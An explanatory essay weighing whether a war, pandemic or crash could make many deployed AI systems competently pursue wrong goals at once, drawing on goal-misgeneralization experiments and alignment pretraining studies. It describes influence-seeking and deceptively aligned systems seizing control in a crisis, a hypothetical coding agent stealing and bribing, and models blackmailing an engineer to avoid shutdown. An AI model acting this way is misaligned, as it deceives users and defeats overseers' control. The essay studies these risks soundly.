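# Would a crisis make many AI systems pursue the wrong goals at once? The skeptical case

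## The scenario and the four premises it needs

A machine-learning system learns from a limited set of situations and is then used in others. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. Some shifts are small, such as a new camera on a factory line. A war, a pandemic or a financial collapse is a large one, because it changes prices, habits, rules and supplies that had stayed much the same while the training data was collected. Systems often perform worse after a shift. Some writers on AI risk worry about a more specific scenario, in which a crisis might leave many deployed systems as skilled as before but pursuing goals their designers never intended, all in the same period. The scenario combines a finding from small laboratory experiments with a story about how failures spread.

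### Two ways to fail outside training

The usual illustration is a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, an obstacle course that runs from left to right. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program toward whatever behavior earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the right-hand end as capably as before and generally ignored the coin.

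The reward had no flaw. Getting the coin was the intended goal, the one the designers wanted the system to pursue. Going right was a proxy goal, a different goal that leads to nearly the same behavior during training, and it was apparently easier to learn. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, because the two goals lead to different behavior there. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent scored almost the same, so the coins it collected were probably ones it ran into on its way right.

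An agent can also fail by dying or getting stuck before it reaches either the coin or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues, in their conference slides, give the example of changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. This is a capability failure, in which the system acts incompetently in the new situation and pursues no particular goal. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal.

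Another experiment from Shah and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Their agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and accumulated penalties, even though its past rewards were among its inputs. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made its score worse. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while capability failures bring only accidents. That may understate the harm from capability failures, since accidents in a power grid or a hospital can be serious.

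Both teams had to turn "acts as if pursuing a goal" into something they could check. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, that a system pursuing some reward produced it or that a mechanism with a fixed rule and no aim did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its path is, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking explanation than under the fixed-rule one. They write the second condition as p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), where τ is the path. In a small grid world, they could do the calculation in full. The probability of the goal-seeking explanation was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where its target used to be, and about 0.07 for an agent whose skills had failed. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that groups of interacting systems do not fit the framework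 naturally. The second limitation is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the framework to a crisis, where the concern is how groups of systems interact.

Shah and colleagues offer a definition that covers any learning system, and they add a condition. In the new situation, the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal, but its behavior must fit some other goal instead. "Able" provisionally means that a little tuning (a better prompt, or brief further training) would get the system to do the task well. The definition describes behavior and doesn't require the system to have desires or a goal stored inside it.

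The added condition narrows the scenario. For example, software that allocates hospital beds might keep filling them as usual during an epidemic while urgent cases wait. This is goal misgeneralization if a little tuning would have made the software handle the surge, but a capability failure if it would have had to learn the job afresh, even if its behavior looks purposeful. Telling the two apart takes an experiment on the system, which news stories about the failure will rarely include.

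Usage has stayed fairly stable since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses the coin example, and it distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system a poor stand-in for the intended goal.

It is much less clear how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. Shah and colleagues admit that they built many of their examples to display it, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found cases only in demonstrations and none in deployed systems. It adds that if a badly wrong goal tends to come with damaged skills, developers are unlikely to deploy the system at all. But developers can only reject a system for faults they notice before deployment, and they would see no sign of a proxy goal that differs from the intended goal only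 during a pandemic. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each run in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and examines whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict how an agent will behave. These are still reinforcement-learning agents in test environments, which are very different from a bank or a ministry.

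### Christiano's cascade

The crisis scenario comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), a forum post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sketches how AI might realistically go wrong. He tells two stories. In one, AI systems keep getting better at hitting easily measured targets, and human control slowly fades. The other ends suddenly and goes roughly like this.

Training tries out many candidate policies and keeps those that score well. Some candidates may be influence-seeking systems, which behave well only while doing so gains them influence. Scoring well is a good way to gain influence, so these systems score well too, and selection does not remove them. Christiano does not claim to know how common they would be, though he finds it "very plausible" that they would turn up by default. Meanwhile, society hands more and more of its work to machines, until it could not recover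 from a correlated failure, meaning failures of several systems that occur together more often than independent failures would. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the control they could hold after a catastrophe than from continued good behavior.

Christiano expects the catastrophe to come in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He expects this because that would be the first moment when recovery is impossible, and because such periods produce local shocks. In his scenario, a few automated systems go wrong in response to one of these shocks. Their failure turns the shock into a larger disturbance, which pushes more systems further from their training conditions, and these fail in turn. People add failures of their own as they become frightened and their institutions break down.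 Christiano warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

This passage describes two mechanisms without separating them. Influence-seeking systems may understand the crisis perfectly well, but they go wrong because it changes their incentives and gives them an opportunity. Systems further along in the cascade go wrong because the world no longer resembles their training. Christiano writes only that these later systems "start failing", which could mean that they stop working or that they competently do the wrong thing. One commenter under the post gave this vagueness as a reason for believing the story less. Because the words would fit a cascade of capability failures just as well, the passage alone does not quite state the scenario.

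Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant. It learns to arrange Alice's social life before COVID-19, when she usually meets her friends in restaurants. The intended goal is to schedule meetings where Alice prefers them, and the proxy goal is to schedule them in restaurants. When the pandemic arrives, Alice wants video calls. The assistant is as fluent and well informed as before, but it keeps urging her to meet in restaurants. In the imagined dialogue, it tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID, and she gives in.

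They then argue more generally that every training process has "fixed" features that never varied while it ran, such as the absence of a pandemic or major world war, and cheap, fairly plentiful clean water in developed countries. A learned goal can come to depend on any of these without being penalized in training. When one of them changes, a few systems may fail and push the world further from training conditions, which could set off a cascade (they cite Christiano here). The argument takes one paragraph and seems to be the closest thing in print to a full statement of the scenario.

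The scheduling assistant and the influence-seeking system require different evidence. The assistant has no strategy, so it would have made the same mistake in its first week if somebody had tested it on a simulated pandemic. Broader training and better tests ought to help. An influence-seeking system might pass that test, because passing keeps it in use. Arguments about training data and robustness therefore apply mostly to systems that have merely learned a proxy goal, which are the systems the scenario depends on.

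The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a simple proxy goal can turn into influence-seeking when a system is good enough at planning. In another of Shah and colleagues' hypotheticals, a coding system has learned the proxy goal of getting people to click "merge" on its work. Writing useful code is the best way to get clicks until the system understands its own position well enough to steal money and bribe people into clicking.

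Christiano's later explanation of simultaneous failure puts more emphasis on strategic behavior by AI systems. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes two routes to failure: reward hacking, in which systems earn reward by corrupting the measurements that determine it, and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training for strategic reasons. Neither depends on a war or a pandemic, so rejecting the crisis scenario does not rule out either one.

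### The premises, and what the skeptics attack

Spelled out for systems that have merely learned a proxy goal, the scenario needs four things to be true:

1. The crisis creates distinguishing situations that training barely covered.
2. The systems stay competent in those situations and follow the proxy goal.
3. Many systems do so in the same period, and in directions that add up.
4. The combined effect outruns people's efforts to correct it.

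Novelty alone does not satisfy premise 1. A pandemic gives a spelling checker plenty of new words, but hardly any situations in which two candidate goals for it would lead to different corrections. The crisis has to disturb something the proxy goal depends on. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who were not writing about crises, suggests how small that disturbance can be. Their agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering keys was nearly always sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were now useless. The task was the same and only the relative scarcity of keys and chests had changed. Changes in what is scarce are a large part of what a war or a pandemic brings.

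One objection to premise 1 is that today's language models were trained on an enormous amount of text about wars, plagues and crashes, so even an unprecedented crisis may not be new to them. The game experiments lend this some support. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues are less hopeful about the general case, because developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, and the features that stay fixed in training are the ones nobody thinks to vary.

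Premise 2 attracts the most objections. One is that larger models are more robust, but they may keep their skills without keeping the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the world will respond to its actions and one that scores the outcomes. Better predictions will probably reduce its incompetent mistakes. If its scoring is consistently biased, though, they can also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes. Evidence that scale preserves skills therefore supports half of premise 2, and the skeptic also needs evidence that scale preserves the intended goal.

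The skeptic also objects to premise 2 by arguing that when past crises disrupted AI systems, the systems mostly became less competent, and a forecasting model that produces nonsense is not pursuing any goal. A related claim is that language-model agents fail erratically under strain. If that is right, it weakens premise 3 too, because errors in many different directions tend not to add up.

Premise 3 requires the systems to go wrong at the same time and in the same direction. Assistants with different proxy goals would cause only separate, minor problems. On timing, the skeptic points out that crises unfold unevenly, reaching some countries and industries weeks or months before others and hardly affecting some at all. The proponent has a slightly stronger case on direction. Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization across repeated training runs from different random starting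 points, which suggests that systems with similar training may share a proxy goal. It is unclear how far this applies to products from rival companies.

*Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, treats distribution shift as worrying mainly because it could make violations correlated, and correlated violations could be catastrophic without any warning signs. The worst outcome it describes, in which systems pretend to be safe and then suddenly act together, involves influence-seeking systems. But one of its examples also applies to ordinary proxy goals. Some systems may in effect aim at good evaluations from people, and they behave well as long as those evaluations are reliable. An emergency that leaves supervisors overworked and short of information could make evaluations unreliable in many places at once. *Safety Cases* does not apply the example to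 emergencies, but getting good evaluations is probably the best candidate for a proxy goal that many systems share.

The skeptic disputes premise 4, arguing that people would notice and switch systems off, fall back on manual procedures or ship a fix. How much time they have depends on premise 3, since a few failures at a time are easier to handle than many at once. It also depends on how much of the work AI systems already do. Christiano said in February 2023 that if every system trained by deep learning had turned against people at that moment, "we'd probably be OK". He expected this to become less true as deployment spread.

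All four premises have to hold, which favors the skeptic. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the scenario would have about a 24% chance. This sort of calculation deserves some suspicion, because one can make almost any story look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, and because these premises come in degrees. For example, fewer systems need to fail together if correction is slow.

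A skeptic who refutes one premise defeats this scenario but perhaps not much else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in a catastrophe argument needs its own support, and that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway but leaves other routes to examine. If premise 2 is false because systems in a crisis simply become incompetent, the hospitals and banks that rely on them could still be in serious trouble at the same time. If premise 1 is false because models have learned a lot about crises from their training data, an influence-seeking system would not be hindered and might even use that knowledge.

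No single work appears to argue the skeptical case against this exact scenario. The closest match is a handful of doubts in the comments under Christiano's own post. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections, but they concern Christiano's slow story about measurable targets, not the crisis cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki list six objections to AI catastrophe, including "Humans Will Remain in Control" and "Institutions Will Adapt", which are close to the objection against premise 4, but none is about a crisis that makes many systems pursue the wrong goals. The skeptical case has to be assembled from research that people did for other reasons. Proponents have not written much more about the scenario. Christiano gives it a few paragraphs, and Shah and colleagues give it one.

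## Whether crisis text in the training data protects a model

A program that forecasts sales from three years of supermarket receipts may have no data from a pandemic, and so no basis for predicting sales during one. A large language model's training data, by contrast, includes histories of the 1918 influenza, wartime rationing rules, hospital triage manuals, post-mortems of the 2008 crash and years of daily news about COVID-19. The next crisis will differ in its details, but the training data already describes shortages, panics and governments improvising. On this view, a crisis that is an enormous distribution shift for the sales forecaster is a modest one for the language model, and premise 1 fails.

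The text also includes manuals on what to do when the ordinary rules stop working, and reports from public inquiries on which decisions were mistakes and why. A model could have learned from these that in an emergency, a rule's purpose matters more than the rule itself. The skeptic can therefore claim that the training data covers both the crisis and the right way to behave in it.

Suppose a regional health authority uses a language-model agent to order masks for its hospitals. The intended goal is to get masks to the wards that need them, and the proxy goal is to keep every stockroom full. In an ordinary year, achieving the proxy goal also achieves the intended one. In a pandemic, when masks are scarce, filling a quiet hospital's stockroom takes masks from an overwhelmed one. The agent's training data includes many accounts of the mask shortages of 2020, but that text would protect the agent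 only if it led the agent to pursue the intended goal.

### What a little variety did for game agents

The skeptic's best experimental support comes from CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents and varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training. When it was placed randomly in 2% of levels, the agents were far more likely to go for the coin, and more randomization helped further. If such a small share can have this effect, then training a language model on text that includes a few percent about emergencies might make it more likely to pursue the right goal in a crisis.

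In most of that 2% of levels, running right was no longer enough to earn the reward. A program generated the other 98% with different layouts and obstacles, in a suite of games built to teach robust skills, and the agents did learn such skills. But that variety didn't teach them to pursue the coin, because running right led to the coin in every one of those levels. A library of crises could likewise vary in ways that separate the intended goal from a wrong one, or only in ways that don't.

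A maze experiment in the same paper is less encouraging. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Going straight to the corner now sometimes missed the cheese, so training contained some evidence against the proxy goal. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

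Everyday disruptions may resemble mazes with the cheese a few squares from the corner. The mask agent could get plenty of practice with late shipments and bad flu seasons, but "keep the stockrooms full" would remain a decent guide in all of them. That practice would look like preparation for a pandemic but do little to train the agent out of its proxy goal.

### How rare the telling cases can be

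*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem on how much variety is enough. The theorem uses two quantities, α and ε. α is the share of training situations that are distinguishing, meaning that the two goals lead to different behavior in them. ε is how far below the best possible average score a system may be when training stops. Training never finds the perfect policy (rule for choosing actions), so in practice ε is above zero.

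Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and take a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere. In the non-distinguishing situations, a share of 1 − α, it does exactly as well as the best policy, since whatever is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the intended goal. In the distinguishing situations, a share of α, the worst case is that it scores 0 where the best policy scores 1. Its average shortfall is therefore at most

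(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

If α ≤ ε, the shortfall is within the tolerance, and training can end with this policy.

For example, suppose one training situation in 10,000 is distinguishing (α = 0.0001) and training tolerates an average shortfall of ε = 0.001. Over 10,000 situations, the proxy-following policy loses at most 1 point, while the tolerance allows 10. A developer who watches only the average score could not tell it from a policy that has the right goal but occasionally makes small mistakes. Now suppose that in a crisis 90% of situations are distinguishing and the proxy-following policy loses at least half a point in each. Its average shortfall is then at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

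The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it tends to. A policy with the intended goal more than meets the same test, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions rather than others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar lemma for training that is wholly ambiguous between two goals, which also shows only that the trained agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

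The same arithmetic can support the skeptic. If following the proxy goal loses at least half a point in every distinguishing situation, the average shortfall is at least α × 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, training rules out the policy if α is above 0.002, or one situation in 500. Training could therefore reject a proxy goal that does badly in crises even if crises were rare in the training data.

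There is a catch, though, which is that α has a different value for each proxy goal. The mask agent might have learned to share supplies sensibly when a strike or a storm cuts off one hospital, yet fall back on filling stockrooms when demand surges everywhere at once. The strikes and storms do not count toward α for that more complicated proxy goal, because it recommends the right thing in them. The total amount of crisis material in training can be large while α, for the proxy goal that matters, is close to zero. (A more complicated proxy goal may also be less likely to be learned in the first place, which is the sort of consideration the theorem leaves out.)

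Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. CoinRun's 2% falls between these, though nobody had tried smaller shares in that game. Since the threshold differed tenfold between such similar games, these results are a poor basis for predicting the threshold for a language model, which starts its later training with far more knowledge than a maze agent has.

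The threshold also depends on how developers choose the training situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible score in that level. An agent that always heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so this method keeps selecting those levels. They prove that a policy that comes close to minimizing its worst-case regret will also do nearly as well as possible after any shift within the space of levels. In their experiments, the strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, prevented the problem in all three games at every share above zero that they tried. A version that had to estimate that score did worse than standard training in the most complex game, because bad estimates led it to select the wrong levels.

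This seems to me the most promising route for the skeptic, if skeptics include people who build these systems. Developers don't have to wait for real crises to happen.

Developers can search for simulated situations in which a system does badly and train on those. The method assumes that they can train in situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals once they find them, and that the reward there reliably favors the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases, which are common in crises. People still argue about which school closures in 2020 were justified, so a developer who simulates a pandemic has no agreed way to score a decision to close schools.

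### Which proxy goals agents learn

Since the theorem leaves out inductive bias, experiments have to show which of the available goals an agent picks up. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that can be achieved more often, as collecting keys can compared with opening chests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests this kind of question on a larger scale. Its agents learned to reach an object of a given color and shape, and then faced pairs of other objects. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required its choices between these objects to be consistent.

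Shape usually counted for more than color in these agents, but color counted for more in one of the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained to reach a yellow line, and then offered a yellow gem and a red line, went for the gem 89% of the time. The two teams used different networks and images, and either could explain the difference. These results suggest that a description of the task is not enough to predict which proxy goal an agent will learn.

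The order of training also mattered. Agents that learned one goal and then another kept some preference for the first. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A similar effect in language models would weaken the skeptic's case, because crisis training that shares most of its features with ordinary work might mainly strengthen what the model already learned from that work. But the comparison is loose, because the agents were small image-processing networks with at most two training stages. A predictive model that ignored the order of the stages also did nearly as well as one that included it.

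### From reading to acting

The game agents earned reward for their actions, but a language model's first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, rewards it for predicting the next word. Accurate prediction earns the same reward whether the mayor in a passage hides the death toll or closes the theaters. In the terms of the theorem, a million pages about pandemics can leave α at zero, because none of them puts the system in a situation where it acts and earns more for following the intended goal.

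Knowledge of past crises could even make matters worse. If the mask agent's goal is full stockrooms, what it has read about 2020 gives it reason to order early, from several suppliers, before prices rise. It would hoard more skillfully than an agent that had read nothing about past crises. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills, since an agent without them fails. Crisis text may help to meet that requirement. It makes a capability failure less likely, which is good for the hospitals, but it also supports the claim in premise 2 that systems stay competent.

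Two studies provide direct evidence that language models can have the relevant information and fail to act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave a model a series of choices between options with unknown payoffs, along with a formula for deciding which to try next. The model's working was correct 89% of the time, but it often didn't use the result when choosing. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. That activity often contained better information about the situation than the model's moves reflected. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

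These results are only partly relevant. Walking into a wall serves no goal, so it is a capability failure, and the models were modest and the games simple. Okcu and colleagues also found that their measure of the gap between the model's beliefs and its actions fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when the model could reason before moving. Better reasoning may well close most of such a gap, but it would not by itself change what the mask agent is trying to achieve.

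### Text about how an AI should behave

The skeptic can reasonably answer the point about prediction. Developers build assistants from text predictors, so an assistant's behavior may start from the model's expectations about how an AI system would behave. Training text could then shape that behavior even without any reward for behaving well. Several experiments in 2026 tested this, but none involved wars, pandemics or crashes.

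Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on largely the same web text but varied the material about AI. They tested the models on thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned (against the developers' intentions) but useful for goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding documents in which AI systems face such choices and behave well, at about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. In scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The effect persisted after the models were further trained as assistants. With a prompt asking for good behavior, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared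 with 9% for the model trained on the added documents.

That is a large effect from training on documents alone. But the documents showed which option an AI system chose and often explained why it rejected the alternative, which a history of the 1918 influenza would not do. The test was also easy to pass, with two options and a single reply, and the later training involved no reinforcement learning.

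For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers gave the same kind of documents to a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. On the original scenarios, the model that had read about well-behaved AI still did better than one that had read about badly behaved AI, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the two scored about the same on most tests. In multi-step tasks with tools, neither differed on average from a model that had read no such documents. Crisis work by deployed agents would look much more like those tasks than like a two-option question.

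*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the documents and stories did not target that test. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

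One plausible reason the benefit lasted at Anthropic and faded at OpenAI is that the later training differed. OpenAI's researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior, which pushed in the same direction as the documents. The documents also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Kutasov and colleagues also hypothesize that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on the expectations it formed in pretraining. On this view, a model in the blackmail test treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. If a model's safety training contains no emergencies, its behavior in one might then come from what it has read, as the skeptic hopes. But the relevant text would be about what AI systems do in emergencies, and much of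 it is science fiction in which the machine takes over. Those stories might influence the model more than sober manuals written for human officials.

They also trained the model on thousands of near-copies of the test in which it refused to misbehave each time, but this reduced bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, did equally well and generalized better to other tests. This suggests that training a model on simulated pandemics may prepare it for a crisis less well than training it to explain why an emergency changes what it should do.

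### When text and practice disagree

The closest test of the skeptic's claim is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents, about half of which described dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out the work. They trained another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice, so the examples didn't indicate which goal was intended. When the researchers then made the two goals conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

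This is good evidence for the skeptic. α was zero during practice, and the text in the models' training data determined which goal they pursued. A proponent of the crisis scenario therefore cannot assume that a model with no practice in emergencies will pursue the wrong goal.

But the result was fragile. The researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter when asked and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who interviewed the model about its principles would have learned very little about how it would act.

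This 2% may be comparable to the 2% in CoinRun. In both experiments, a few cases in which the two goals called for different actions had more influence than the many in which they called for the same one. Those cases favored the intended goal in CoinRun but the other goal here, as they might in a real company whose records include a few occasions when someone cut corners to save money. The effect also worked in the opposite direction, since 164 charter-following examples cut the second model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. Including a few well-chosen emergencies in a model's practice could therefore do a lot of good.

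Models were less reliable at following rules they had only read about. In one experiment, the models practiced only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. This is a problem for the skeptic, because a crisis is likely to require a model to follow rules it has read about but never practiced.

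The method of practice also mattered. Reading the charter documents gave a model an advantage of 34 percentage points over one that had not read them under imitation, but only 8 points under reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the charter-trained model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues warn that they ran most conditions only once, in a simple invented setting, and that AI companies probably have better methods than the public ones they used.

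### How far the objection reaches

The objection answers the worry that a language model would be bewildered by events unlike anything in its data, but the crisis scenario involves systems that cope well and pursue the wrong goal. To counter premise 1, the skeptic needs models to have been trained on emergencies in which the likely proxy goals and the intended goal diverge, or at least on text that makes clear what an AI system should aim for in them. Where developers have supplied such training, the experiments give some reason to expect models to pursue the intended goal. Ordinary histories and news reports are a much weaker safeguard, and they offer no protection for systems that do not learn from text, such as sales forecasters and credit-scoring models.

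The proponent also cannot establish premise 1 just by saying that crises are rare in training. Under the assumptions above, one situation in 500 could be enough. And after practice that favored neither goal, one dispatcher model's reading led it to follow the charter in 90% of the cases where the goals conflicted. A convincing case would name a proxy goal, explain why training would favor it, and show that neither practice nor reading had discouraged it.

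Crisis text in the training data probably protects a model least in the parts of a future crisis that have no precedent. People managed the pandemics and crashes in the historical record, with automated systems in supporting roles. Very little text, apart from fiction, covers how thousands of AI agents should order masks, extend credit or route supplies when they are all responding to the same shortage and to each other.

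## Whether larger models keep their goals as well as their skills

Suppose the health authority in the mask example had built its agent on a small language model. In a pandemic, the agent might lose track of a long exchange with a supplier or place the same order twice. Larger models, which have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), make fewer mistakes of this kind. The skeptic concludes that larger systems will cope better with unfamiliar conditions, so the crisis scenario should become less likely with each generation.

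### Larger models keep more of their skill

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness by interfering with how models write. A language model produces text one token at a time, and in this test it normally chose the token it rated most probable. The researchers blocked that first choice at the start of each word, so the model had to continue with its second. They then took school arithmetic problems the model usually solved and counted how many it could still solve.

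Larger base models, which have had only pretraining, generally did better, but not steadily. In the Qwen2.5 family, the base model with 0.5 billion parameters still solved 6% of its problems. The 3-billion model solved 23%, the 7-billion model 8%, the 32-billion model 59% and the 72-billion model only 39%. With at most 100 problems per model, small differences mean little, but the drop between the two largest models is probably more than noise. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, also solved 6% at 0.5 billion parameters, but 93% at 32 billion and 85% at 72 billion.

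The researchers read the failures of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found mostly breakdowns. The model repeated a fragment until it ran out of space, or broke 216 into 200 + 16, then 200 + 10 + 6, and so on without ever answering. These are capability failures, and larger models had fewer of them. But size helped only when the task could be done another way. Python has no synonym for "return", and when such words were blocked, almost no model of any size wrote a working program.

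Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a version of the skeptic's claim for a much simpler model, which has one layer and learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. An adversary may move the tasks it faces away from the expected ones by a distance of up to ρ. The worst error this can cause is at most

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder,

where d is the number of inputs, m is the width of the model's attention heads (a measure of its capacity), N is the number of examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Suppose the first penalty dominates and users can tolerate an extra error of t. Then C₁ρ√(d/m) ≤ t, which gives ρ ≤ (t/C₁)√(m/d). The shift that the model can withstand grows with the square root of m, so four times the capacity buys twice the tolerance. The second penalty does not contain m, though, so on this bound extra capacity eventually stops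 helping unless the model also sees more examples.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a few labeled examples of a classification task, flipped some of the labels, and measured its tolerance, the largest share of flipped labels at which it stayed above 70% accuracy. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels had almost no tolerance at any size, so a model had to be able to do the task before it could tolerate wrong labels. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models given eight examples, tolerance rose from 44% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59% at 3 billion. With four examples, tolerance was slightly higher at 3 billion parameters (60%) than at 7 billion (57%).

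Some of these figures are odd, because the researchers describe flipping at most half of the labels. If the figures are right, some models stayed accurate when most of their examples were wrong, which they could do only by relying on what they had learned before. That is useful when a saboteur has supplied the wrong examples, but in a pandemic the surprising examples may be correct, and a model that discounts them would keep behaving as it did before.

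### Right once and right every time

A deployed system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so its accuracy on a single try can be misleading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average fell to 86%.

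If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure was higher because errors clustered on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

Smaller models' scores fell much more under the stricter standard. The weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 69% on a single try and 19% when it had to be consistent. Larger models were usually more reliable than smaller ones in the same family, but Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon (86%) beat its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon (81%). Greater size also doesn't reliably make the remaining errors more predictable, as measured by error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that changes from one attempt to the next.

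Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so these rates overstate how often models err in everyday use. Most of the wrong answers were misreadings of images, which have little to do with crises. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are more relevant because a crisis presents many familiar situations with one important detail changed.

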